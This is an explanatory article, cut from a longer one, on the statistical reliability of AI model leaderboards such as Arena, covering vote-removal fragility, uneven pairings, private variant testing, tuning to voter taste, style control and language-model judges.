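| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena prompts, language model as judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Arena, images | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

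The two studies' figures for web development differ by a factor of ten, perhaps because the studies searched and handled data differently. Each figure is only an upper limit on the smallest number of changes needed.

MT-bench is the exception among the language-model datasets. It has 80 carefully designed questions, and changing its leader from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 required removing 2.74% of the experts' votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and better questions make its rankings more robust. But MT-bench also has only six models, so it has fewer close pairs. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing 13 votes, or 0.39%, was enough to swap its second and third places. The size of the leader's lead therefore probably matters at least as much as the quality of the votes.

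### Does fragility add anything to overlapping intervals?

Removing two votes erased one GPT-4 version's lead over the other, but this adds little about which one is better, because ordinary confidence intervals would already have shown a near-tie. The dataset averages about 1,800 votes per model. A model with that many even matches has a margin of error of 16 points, and removing a loss in a match it had a 90% chance of winning raises its rating by only about 0.35 points. GPT-4-1106-preview had more votes than any other model, so the lead was probably well under one point.

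The changes also did not spread far through the ranking. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed the 30 votes that most supported the overall order, the rank correlation with the original was about 0.985, which means that roughly 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models swapped places. Random changes had almost no effect.

They also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-rated model had to overtake the other by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. Between ranks 22 and 23 in the Arena data, the number of removals rose from 2 to 19. So few removals could be enough only if at least one of the two models had few votes, probably a few hundred.

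The percentage of votes removed is a poor measure of fragility because the total includes votes that don't involve either leader. Removing about 86 of Carbon's wins in even matches would erase its 7-point lead over Argon. Those wins are 2% of Carbon's votes but only 0.0009% of the 9.2 million votes on the whole text list.

The percentage also falls as data accumulate, even if the statistical evidence for a lead stays equally strong. Suppose A and B have played n direct matches and A's lead is just large enough for the 95% interval to exclude zero. Removing 1.96 × √n of A's wins would make them level:

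| Direct matches | Wins to remove | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 196 | 2.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,960 | 0.2% |

A lead can therefore pass the usual statistical test and still depend on 0.2% of the votes. Removal tests are useful because they reveal this dependence, while the intervals account only for random error. If 0.2% of a million votes came from automated accounts that always favoured A, those votes could create the entire lead. Collecting more votes would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the lead if the same share of the new votes were false. Removal tests also identify the votes that affect the lead most, so a site can inspect them before it announces a new leader.

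## Can the choice of opponents or of submitted models change the ranking?

The ranking can depend on who played whom and on which models a company chose to publish. More votes make the ratings more precise, but they can't correct for either choice. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, the choice of opponents would affect only the margin of error. When it doesn't hold, different pairings of the same players can produce different rankings.

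Choosing which models to publish has a separate effect, because the best of many scores is usually partly due to luck. On Arena, luck adds about 14 points to the best score among 50 equally good models. Larger gains require real differences between the models, which may include tuning to voters' taste.

### Five players in a chain

An example in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* has five players with these true win rates:

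| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | – | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Player 2 | 1% | – | 60% | 70% | 99% |
| Player 3 | 1% | 40% | – | 60% | 99% |
| Player 4 | 1% | 30% | 40% | – | 51% |
| Player 5 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 49% | – |

Player 1 is the best and player 5 the worst. The results satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, since a better player does at least as well against every opponent. But only four pairs meet, each in a quarter of the matches: 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, and 3 and 5.

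With unlimited matches, the batch fit puts player 3 about 644 points above player 2. It gives player 2 a 2% chance of winning a match between them, although player 2 really wins 60%. The two players never meet, so the fit has to compare them through players 4 and 5:

1. Player 2 beats player 4 70% of the time, which puts it 147 points ahead.
2. Player 4 beats player 5 51% of the time, which puts it 7 points ahead.
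3. Adding these gaps puts player 2 154 points above player 5.
4. Player 3 beats player 5 99% of the time, which puts it 798 points above player 5.

The error is in the third step. Player 2's 154-point lead over player 5 implies a 71% win rate, but player 2 would actually win 99% of their matches. Players 2 and 3 both dominate player 5, but only player 3 is matched against it.

The match record contains no sign of the mistake, because the pairings form a chain with no loops and the fit therefore reproduces all four observed win rates exactly. New matches between the same pairs would also agree with the predictions.

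Confidence intervals calculated by resampling matches measure how much the ratings would vary if the same pairs played again, but not how they would change if other pairs played. Tang, Wang and Jin calculated 90% intervals this way from 10,000 simulated matches. With player 5's rating fixed at zero, player 2's interval ran from 125 to 203 points and player 3's from 726 to 813.

Matches between players 2 and 3 would reveal the error. If all ten pairs played equally often, the fit would rate player 2 about 65 points above player 3 and predict that it wins 59% of their matches, close to the true 60%.

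### When average win rates decide the order

Tang, Wang and Jin also proved that, with unlimited matches, this kind of error can't happen if all players face the same mix of opponents. The fitted ratings then rank players by their average win rate against that mix. Some players can play more matches than others, but strong players must not face strong opponents in a larger share of their matches than weak players do.

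Let q_ij be the share of matches that are between players i and j, P_ij the true expected score of i against j, and E_ij the score the ratings predict.

1. In the best fit, each player's predicted total equals their actual total, so Σ_j q_ij × P_ij = Σ_j q_ij × E_ij.
2. If the pairings don't depend on how strong the players are relative to each other, q_ij = q_i × q_j, where q_i reflects how often player i plays. Dividing both sides by q_i leaves Σ_j q_j × P_ij = Σ_j q_j × E_ij.
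3. The left side is player i's average score against the common mix of opponents. The right side rises with player i's rating, so a player with a higher average must have a higher rating.

Strictly, the condition includes some matches of players against themselves, which count as ties and have little effect in a large pool. The result holds without these self-matches when all pairs play equally often.

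That order is guaranteed to be correct only if the results are strongly transitive. In the earlier example, A narrowly beat both B and C, but B beat C heavily. If every pair plays equally often, the fit puts B 25 points ahead of A. If A and B play each other twice as often as each plays C, with the same win rates, the fit puts A 15 points ahead of B.

Real pools rarely meet the theorem's condition. Tang, Wang and Jin measured the correlation between opponents' ratings, which would be about zero if strength didn't affect the pairings. It was 0.57 in Scrabble, 0.40 in chess and 0.37 on Arena.

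Uneven pairings probably shift Arena's ratings by a few points, which matters mainly for models that are nearly tied. The five-player example produces a large error because player 2's implied win rate against player 5 is 28 percentage points too low, but Arena's results are much closer to additive. Bakshi and colleagues' correction for related models moved no rating by more than 8 points.

### Giving rare pairs more weight

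Arena samples some models more often than others. The April 2026 version of its policy mentions extra sampling for new and leading models. Arena says it reweights the votes to keep its scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it sets.

A common reweighting divides each match's weight by how often its pair plays. If A meets B twice as often as it meets C, each match against B counts half as much as each match against C. The fit then estimates the ratings that equal pairings would produce.

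In the three-player example, reweighting moves A from 15 points ahead of B to 25 points behind. This removes the effect of the uneven sampling but makes the ranking worse, because A usually beats both other players. "Unbiased" here means that the ratings match, on average, those from equal pairings, which can still put the players in the wrong order.

Reweighting can't help with the chain of five players, because the four pairs that meet already count equally and the other six have no matches to reweight. Arena also has many pairs with no matches, since a model it retired in 2024 could never have met one released in 2026.

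Correcting for uneven sampling also makes the ratings noisier when some pairs have only a few matches. Suppose A is evenly matched with both B and C, but plays 1,000 matches against B and 10 against C. To give the two opponents equal influence, each match against C must count 100 times as much as one against B. This raises the standard error of A's average score from 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points, because half of the average now depends on ten matches.

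### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Besides matchmaking, a leaderboard depends on decisions by the companies that submit models and the site that hosts them about which models to test, how often to show them and which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined these choices on Arena, using records of about 2 million matches and 243 public models from 42 organisations. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

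Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 matches between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Arena discards votes when a response reveals the model's identity, so the study shouldn't have affected the ratings. They counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images.

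These counts are approximate because models' answers about who made them can be wrong. Some of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass prompts on to other models, gave their name as ChatGPT. The three months also ended just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, so Meta may look more unusual in these counts than it would over a longer period.

Singh and colleagues argue that this testing gave a few companies an undisclosed advantage, because they could test many versions and publish only the best score. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025. The Cohere example is less clear, because Singh and colleagues submitted private versions for their study and say that Cohere had never submitted any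 before.

Some models also appeared far more often than others. The researchers calculated the share of each day's matches that included each model, then recorded the highest figure for each organisation. It reached 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta, but only about 3% for the start-up Reka and the non-profit Allen AI. These maximums exaggerate the usual rates, because each daily figure came from only 100 to 204 collected matches and organisations with more models had more chances of an unusually high figure. Still, a tenfold difference is too large to be due to chance. Arena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience.

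More matches also give companies more data about what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open-source models left out open-weight ones, and put the total for open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' estimates for the two groups add up to a similar 38.6%, so much of the dispute is about which models to call open.

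### Retired models

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by March and April 2025, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Counting both official retirements and models it showed very rarely, Arena had retired about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. These rates differ by at most about nine percentage points.

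A retired model keeps its old results but gets no new ones. In a simulation of four models, the prompts changed from one kind of task to another. On the first task, model D usually lost to each of the other three. On the second, it beat B 80% of the time and C 90% of the time. Retiring D halfway through changed the ranking because its record came almost entirely from the task it was bad at.

This shows how retirement can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure the error on Arena. Few real models are likely to go from losing 90% of matches against an opponent to winning 80%.

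Singh and colleagues also warn that retirements could divide models into groups with too few links between them. In a second simulation, restricting which of seven models could meet put four of them in the wrong order. Retiring a model doesn't remove its old matches, so existing links remain, but new models may have too few links to old ones. The researchers didn't show that Arena's record had split into separate groups.

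### How much luck does the best variant have?

Suppose a company tests 50 equally good variants of a model and publishes only the one with the highest score. That score will usually be too high, because the winner tends to be a variant that got lucky. With 3,000 even matches per variant, we can estimate the error as follows:

1. By the formula of 347/√n points, each rating has a standard error of 6.3 points.
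2. The highest of 50 independent values from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean.
3. Multiplying these gives a gain of about 14 points.

| Equal variants tested | Average gain from luck |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points |
| 10 | 10 points |
| 27 | 13 points |
| 50 | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues give a gain of 17.7 points for 50 equal variants, but they use √(2 × ln N), an approximation for very large N that is too high for 50. Arena ran its own simulation and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Ties could explain why this is lower than 14. If a third of the votes are ties, each rating's standard error falls to about 5.2 points and the gain to about 12.

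Arena's estimate is therefore reasonable. A 14-point advantage raises an expected score only from 50% to 52%, but it is twice Gemini 4 Carbon's lead at the top of the text list in November 2026.

Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in. This is right in the long run, but the speed depends on whether the rating still counts the old votes. If it does, a 14-point gain falls to about 7 points after 3,000 new votes and to 1.4 after 27,000. If the rating uses only new votes, the gain disappears immediately, but the rating is less precise because it is based on fewer votes.

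In reply to the paper, Arena planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if more than ten models had been in testing at once. If the record still included 3,000 old votes, about 9 of the 14 points would remain when the score stopped being provisional.

Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the copies' confidence intervals overlapped. With margins of error of about 21 points, identical models will differ by 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But publishing only the higher score would still have ranked the model four places higher than publishing only the lower one.

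### Real differences between variants

A company's variants usually aren't identical. Different training data or settings can make one better than another, and choosing the highest score then selects for strength as well as luck. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in strength and found that the best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average. A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only ten variants, which doesn't match the main text or the appendix.

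Arena's technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the size of this gain depends entirely on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. It also objects to combining luck with real differences, on the grounds that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

These two parts are easy to separate if both the true ratings and the errors follow bell curves. For the best of 50 variants with 3,000 even matches each, the average gains are:

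| Standard deviation of true ratings | Total gain | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 points | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |
| 40 points | 91 | 89 | 2 |

The more the variants really differ, the less luck contributes, because the best variant is more likely to get the highest score. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points in their scores. If each variant had about 3,000 votes, only about 3 of the 50 points would come from luck. The paper is therefore right that testing many variants can raise a company's score by far more than 11 points, but most of a gain that large reflects voters' real preferences.

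A second experiment on Arena compared two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. The 38-point difference is just larger than its 95% margin of error of about 34 points, which suggests that it is real, but one pair is too few to estimate how much variants usually differ.

Private testing can still make comparisons between companies misleading. In another of the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose from several variants, while the stronger family had only one submission. The published model may have deserved its rank, but that rank was a poor guide to which company usually made better models.

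### Tuning to what voters like

A variant can also improve its rating by suiting Arena's users without getting better at other tasks. Singh and colleagues tested this by training three copies of a Cohere model with different shares of Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

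| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Raising the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112% and corresponds to about 204 rating points against this one opponent. Performance on MMLU did not improve. Arena data may be so useful partly because prompts repeat. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

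Arena objected that the experiment used an automated judge and no human votes, so it doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair because training that raises GPT-4o's scores may have a smaller effect on human votes, even though ArenaHard ranks models in nearly the same order as Arena. MMLU can't show whether the answers became more helpful, since it only tests multiple-choice questions. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data improves results on similar prompts, but weak evidence of how much it would raise a model's Arena rating.

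Meta's Llama 4 Maverick became the best-known case of tuning to voters in April 2025. An experimental version reached second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model Meta had released to the public.

Arena published more than 2,000 matches played by the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had submitted. In these matches, the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, 2025, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long-context tasks*). Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version for human preference (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). In Arena's test, the public version came 32nd, below several older models, according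 to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 places. The best of 27 equally good variants would gain only about 13 points by chance, and even the 38-point gap between the two Aya-Vision-32B variants contained only nine other models. Voters probably preferred the experimental version. Its rating may have been accurate for the model they saw, but it was a poor estimate for the model that people could download.

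Arena's team defended this kind of tuning more generally, calling it "a positive thing" if testing and data help companies suit millions of people's preferences, according to The Decoder. This makes sense if the company releases the tuned model and its users want the same things as Arena's voters. But if a model earned its high rating partly through length and formatting, the rating is less useful to someone who needs short, accurate answers.

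### What Arena's rules now allow

Arena's current policy addresses the Maverick problem. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants to list a model before its public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. It must also release the model within two weeks of the score and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

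The policy goes less far on private testing. Here is how it compares with the five changes that Singh and colleagues recommended:

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena shares unreleased models' results privately with their developers |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Companies may test several, within the system's capacity |
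| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually samples public models equally, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

If a company tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. The policy doesn't specify how many are enough or whether the earlier votes still count afterwards. At least one model in every match must be public, and at least 20% of matches must be between two public models. These rules limit how much private testing can displace other matches.

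Dishonest voting can also change the ranking, especially among models with similar ratings. Huang and colleagues found that a few votes can decide the order of such models.

Arena keeps the scores of unreleased variants private, so outsiders can't separate luck from real improvement in a new model's score. The number of variants alone would give them only an upper estimate of the luck, such as 13 points for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each. Without the variants' scores, the simplest check is to compare the published rating with one calculated only from votes cast after the model's release.

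## What does one rating hide when voters and prompts differ?

A single rating averages over everyone who votes and everything they ask. It can predict the average vote correctly and still be badly wrong for individual voters, because opposite tastes cancel out. On Arena, predictions improve a lot when they take the prompt into account, but ratings for one kind of prompt need far more votes. Replacing the human voters with a language model usually keeps the rated models in roughly the same order but changes the gaps between their ratings.

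### Pooling two groups of voters

Suppose half of the voters are programmers, for whom model A is 400 points better than B, and B is 400 points better than C. The other half ask simple questions and find the three models equally good. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the combined votes don't:

| Match | Programmers | Other voters | All votes | Batch fit's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
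| A against B | 90.9% | 50% | 70.5% | 66.0% |
| B against C | 90.9% | 50% | 70.5% | 66.0% |
| A against C | 99.0% | 50% | 74.5% | 79.0% |

Each 70.5% win rate corresponds to a gap of 151 points. Together, the two gaps predict that A beats C 85.0% of the time, but A wins only 74.5%. If every pair plays equally often, the batch fit puts neighbouring models 115 points apart, and all three predictions are off by about 4.5 percentage points.

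Differences between prompts have the same effect as differences between voters. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that win rates averaged over many prompts no longer follow the expected-score formula, even if it holds for each prompt.

Groups with opposite tastes cause a worse problem. Suppose half of the voters like long explanations and choose A over B 90.9% of the time, while the other half like short answers and choose B 90.9% of the time. Each model wins half of all votes, so the two have equal ratings, although every voter has a clear favourite. The ratings correctly predict that a randomly chosen voter has a 50% chance of choosing A, so they pass a calibration check. But the log loss is 0.693 with one set of ratings and would be 0.305 with separate ratings for each group.

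The ratings also depend on who votes. If people who like long explanations grow from 50% to 60% of the voters, A wins 58.2% of the votes and leads by 57 points, although the models and everyone's tastes have not changed.

### Do most Arena votes cancel out?

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that disagreement of this kind makes Arena's overall ranking largely misleading. They analysed 89,193 votes with a winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages, and found that 72% of the votes cancel out because another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models.

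This figure is weak evidence of disagreement between groups of voters. Suppose every voter has the same 64% chance of choosing the better model. Out of 100 votes, about 36 would go to the worse model and cancel 36 votes for the better one, so 72% would cancel even though all voters have the same tastes. If every vote were a coin toss, about 90% would cancel, assuming the votes were spread evenly over all pairs of models.

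The paper also calls the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable because, by its calculation, the 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place gives the leader only a 53% chance of winning. The usual formula gives 57%. The paper gets 53% by using powers of e, although its own definition of the ratings uses powers of ten. Even a gap this small can be statistically significant, since after about 185 direct votes without ties, the 95% interval for a 50-point lead excludes zero.

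The main evidence comes from Moondra and colleagues, who fitted separate ratings to 388 groups of votes, such as all German prompts or all English coding prompts. Ratings for a single language predicted that language's votes much better than the overall ratings did. But the researchers tested each group's ratings on the same votes they had used to fit them, and they accepted groups with as few as 50 votes.

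Connecting 52 models takes at least 51 matches, so a group of 50 votes can't put them all on one scale. For creative writing in Italian, for example, voters preferred an experimental Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to one of Amazon's Nova models. Nobody compared models across these two pairs, but the fit still ranked all four.

With so few votes, a good fit is almost guaranteed. Even if 50 votes were decided by coin toss, the fit could assign near certainty to every result by making the rating gaps huge, provided the pairings contained no repeats or loops. The small number of votes also weakens the paper's finding that ratings within a language are about a hundred times as spread out as the overall ratings. Moondra and colleagues take the wide spread as a sign that speakers of the same language agree, but small samples also produce wide spreads. Random groups of votes had narrower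 spreads, but that comparison is fair only if those groups were as small as the language groups.

The paper proposes replacing the overall ranking with a few rankings that together cover most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner a high enough probability. Five rankings covered more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. However, a vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it, which amounts to choosing the ranking after seeing the result. A ranking with very wide rating gaps and its exact reverse would together cover every vote, without containing any information about the voters.

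A single list of overall ratings is a weak guide to individual votes, since it gave the winner at least a 70% chance in only 10.3% of them. This is partly because the models are close in rating, and a 70% prediction requires a lead of 147 points. Language may well matter too. The top five models' ranks within language families differed from their overall ranks by 5 to 14 places on average, but chance also moves ranks a long way when 52 models are ranked from a small group of votes. A convincing test would fit ratings to some of the votes in a language and use them to predict the rest.

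### Ratings for a single prompt

Frick and colleagues ran a test of this kind for prompts instead of languages. Their method, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, trains a language model to produce a separate set of ratings for each prompt:

1. Take an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a rating for each of 130 models.
2. Give it a prompt from Arena and use its ratings for the two competing models to predict the vote.
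3. Adjust the language model to lower the log loss, and repeat this for up to 1.5 million votes.

They then predicted 41,507 votes held out of training. Ordinary ratings beat a forecast that gave every outcome the same probability, and the best prompt-specific ratings beat the ordinary ones by several times that margin.

This is good evidence that the prompt matters, because the method was not fitted to these votes. It is compatible with the finding by Bakshi and colleagues that more flexible rating methods hardly improve predictions on Arena. The methods they tested gave each pair of models a single win rate, whereas here the prediction for a pair changes with the prompt. One set of ratings can fit average win rates well even if the result of each vote depends heavily on the prompt.

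Frick and colleagues also used the ratings to build a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest rating for that prompt. It sent many mathematics prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to Gemini-Exp-1206. Arena tested four versions of the router in January 2025 and collected 8,616 votes. The best version scored 1389 points, 25 more than Gemini-Exp-1206, the strongest single model the router could use. A 25-point lead predicts that the router would win 53.6% of matches between the two. If the four versions were equally good, luck would add about 8 points to the best one's score, but all four beat Gemini-Exp-1206.

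Two people can type the same question and want different answers, but the method still pools their votes.

### What prompt-specific ratings cost

The simplest way to rate models on one kind of prompt is to fit the Bradley–Terry model only to the votes on those prompts. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts concern SQL, a language for querying databases, so ranking models on SQL would take roughly a million votes across all prompts. Even for common tasks, splitting a model's votes evenly between ten categories makes each margin of error about three times as wide, so a margin of 5 points becomes 16.

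Prompt-to-Leaderboard reduces this problem by learning from all prompts at once. After training, it came close to a category's ordinary ratings using only 100 to 250 prompts from that category and no votes on them. Frick and colleagues tested this on mathematics and on prompts in Chinese, two categories large enough to have ordinary ratings for comparison. Results for rare kinds of prompts are harder to check because there are too few votes for such a comparison. Li and colleagues' low-rank method also shares information between tasks, and it works better than fitting each task separately when votes are scarce.

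Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how much uncertainty remains. They used a set of about 140,000 Arena votes and selected ten models from it. Arena had labelled each prompt with any of ten tags, such as code or mathematics. Their version of the Bradley–Terry model gives each model a basic strength and adds a bonus or penalty for each tag:

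strength on a prompt = basic strength + sum of the effects of the prompt's tags

This leaves 99 numbers to estimate for the ten models, compared with 9 in the ordinary fit. The table shows estimated ranks for single-tag prompts, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Model | Code | Creativity | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 2 (1–7) |
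| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 1 (1–7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 7 (2–9) | 4 (1–7) |

Most of these ranges are too wide to choose a model with confidence. In mathematics, any of the four could be first or seventh. But Grok-4 was first or second for creativity, and Amazon's Nova Pro was last.

The results for mixtures of tags look more certain than they should. For complex coding prompts with six tags, Avelar Menendez and colleagues ranked Grok-4 tenth and last, with no other rank in its range. For code alone, its range was third to eighth. The calculation for a mixture adds up the effects of its tags. If those effects don't combine by addition, the rank can be wrong even though its range is narrow.

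They also studied prompt length, using about 55,000 older votes and five models. For prompts of 14 to 87 tokens, a preview version of GPT-4 ranked first, its June 2023 version second and Vicuna-7B last. Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model's range of possible ranks ran from first to fifth. The fit assumes that each model's strength changes linearly with prompt length, so small errors in the slope become large errors for long prompts. The wide ranges therefore don't show that the models are equally good at long prompts.

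### Controlling for style

The answers also differ in ways that influence voters, such as length and formatting. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and the Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. When they controlled for length and formatting, the ranking changed.

Style control adds extra terms to the batch fit. On the 400-point scale, the prediction becomes:

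E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + γ₁ × d₁ + γ₂ × d₂ + …)/400))

Each d measures how much more of one feature, such as length or the number of headings, A's answer has than B's. Each γ is the value of that feature in rating points, and the fit estimates it together with the ratings. The fit can separate length from strength because the same model's answers vary in length. If a model wins more often with its longer answers, the fit attributes the difference to length.

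Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which corresponds to a gap of 70 points, but A's answers are usually much longer. If the estimated effect of the extra length is 50 points, A's lead after style control is 20. The style-controlled ratings predict that A would win 52.9% of the votes if both models wrote in the same style. A still wins 60% of the actual votes, so the 50 points have to be added back to predict those.

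Style-controlled ratings therefore estimate which answer people would choose if both had the same style, while ordinary ratings estimate which they will actually choose. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which applies the same method to its own votes, style control has been the default on Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. With style control on, a 100-point gap predicts a 64% win rate only between answers that don't differ in style. The same condition applies to win rates predicted from the 2026 Arena ratings, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's 51.0% against Argon.

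In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended style control to include the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. They caution that their analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better. Similarly, if longer answers win because they are more complete, controlling for length removes some of a model's real advantage along with any advantage from padding.

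The correction also uses one average effect for each feature. In the earlier example, half of the voters liked long explanations and half liked short answers, so the fitted effect of length would be zero even though length decided most of the votes.

### When a language model casts the votes

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers ask a language model to judge the answers instead. The results depend heavily on which judge they choose. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports that, on ArenaHard, changing the judge lowered Gemini 2.5's win rate from 79.0% to 49.1% and moved it from second to eighth place. That drop in win rate is equivalent to about 236 rating points.

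In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 4 31B score the answers in 2,000 Arena matches, with 100 prompts for each of 20 models. The resulting ratings differed from those based on human votes by 54 points on average. If the gap between two equal models is off by that much, the predicted win rate is 58% instead of 50%. Some of the error is chance, since even with a perfect judge, a rating from 100 evenly balanced matches is off by about 28 points on average.

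Judge models agree with individual voters much less than the ratings might suggest. Lushtaku and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On English prompts, seven judge models scored between 0.11 and 0.17. But the researchers scored only 0.2 when they judged 200 French and English prompts, so the disagreement comes largely from how subjective the choices are. In three other languages, Lushtaku and colleagues couldn't rule out that the judge models did no better than chance, and they exclude those languages by default.

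### Why the order can be right but the gaps wrong

Kargi and Salinas tested eight judges on 55 models, with about 900 judged appearances per model. The judges' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ratings, but differed from them by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge.

These results are compatible because rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between ratings. Suppose three models have human ratings of 1600, 1500 and 1400, and a judge gives them 1750, 1500 and 1250. The order is identical, so the rank correlation is 1, but the average error is 100 points, and the first model's predicted win rate against the second rises from 64% to 81%. Rank correlation also tends to be higher in a pool that contains both very strong and very weak models, because very unequal models are easy to put in order. In *JudgeArena*, where the 20 models were closer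 in strength, it was only about 0.7 to 0.8.

All eight judges stretched the gaps in this way, rating strong models too high and weak ones too low. Kargi and Salinas attribute this mainly to turning each judgment into a plain win or loss, which gives a narrow win the same weight as a clear one. Their judges scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. The judge and the human voter agreed only 53% of the time, excluding ties, when the average scores were almost equal, but 85% of the time when the scores differed by more than 4 points.

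Another likely reason is that a judge model applies one set of preferences, while human votes combine many. If A's answer is slightly better on most prompts, a consistent judge might pick it 80% of the time, while human voters pick it only about 60% of the time because they disagree with each other.

The remedy, which Kargi and Salinas call Soft-Elo, enters each judgment into the batch fit as a probability:

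P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × s))

Here s is A's average score minus B's, and β sets how much that difference counts. β was estimated from human votes on other models, so the model under test needs no human votes of its own. For one judge, β was 0.6, so a score difference of 0.5 counts as a 57% chance that A wins and a difference of 3 as an 86% chance. The usual method treats both as certain wins.

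| How judgments enter the fit | Average error | Error by judge | Width of 90% intervals, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, ties and losses | 45.9 points | 27.5–63.4 | 132–261 points |
| Probabilities | 17.9 points | 13.6–24.5 | 74–143 points |

Soft-Elo hardly changed the rank correlations, which confirms that the main problem was the scale of the ratings, not their order. The intervals in the last column account for both sampling error and the judge's disagreement with people. Resampling the judged matches measures only sampling error, because a judge that overrates a model does so in every sample.

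To account for both, the researchers used conformal prediction. They took 27 models with known human ratings and compared each one's error with its standard error. They then found the multiple of the standard error that covered about 90% of these errors, and used it to set intervals for the other 28 models. With Soft-Elo, the intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the judge.

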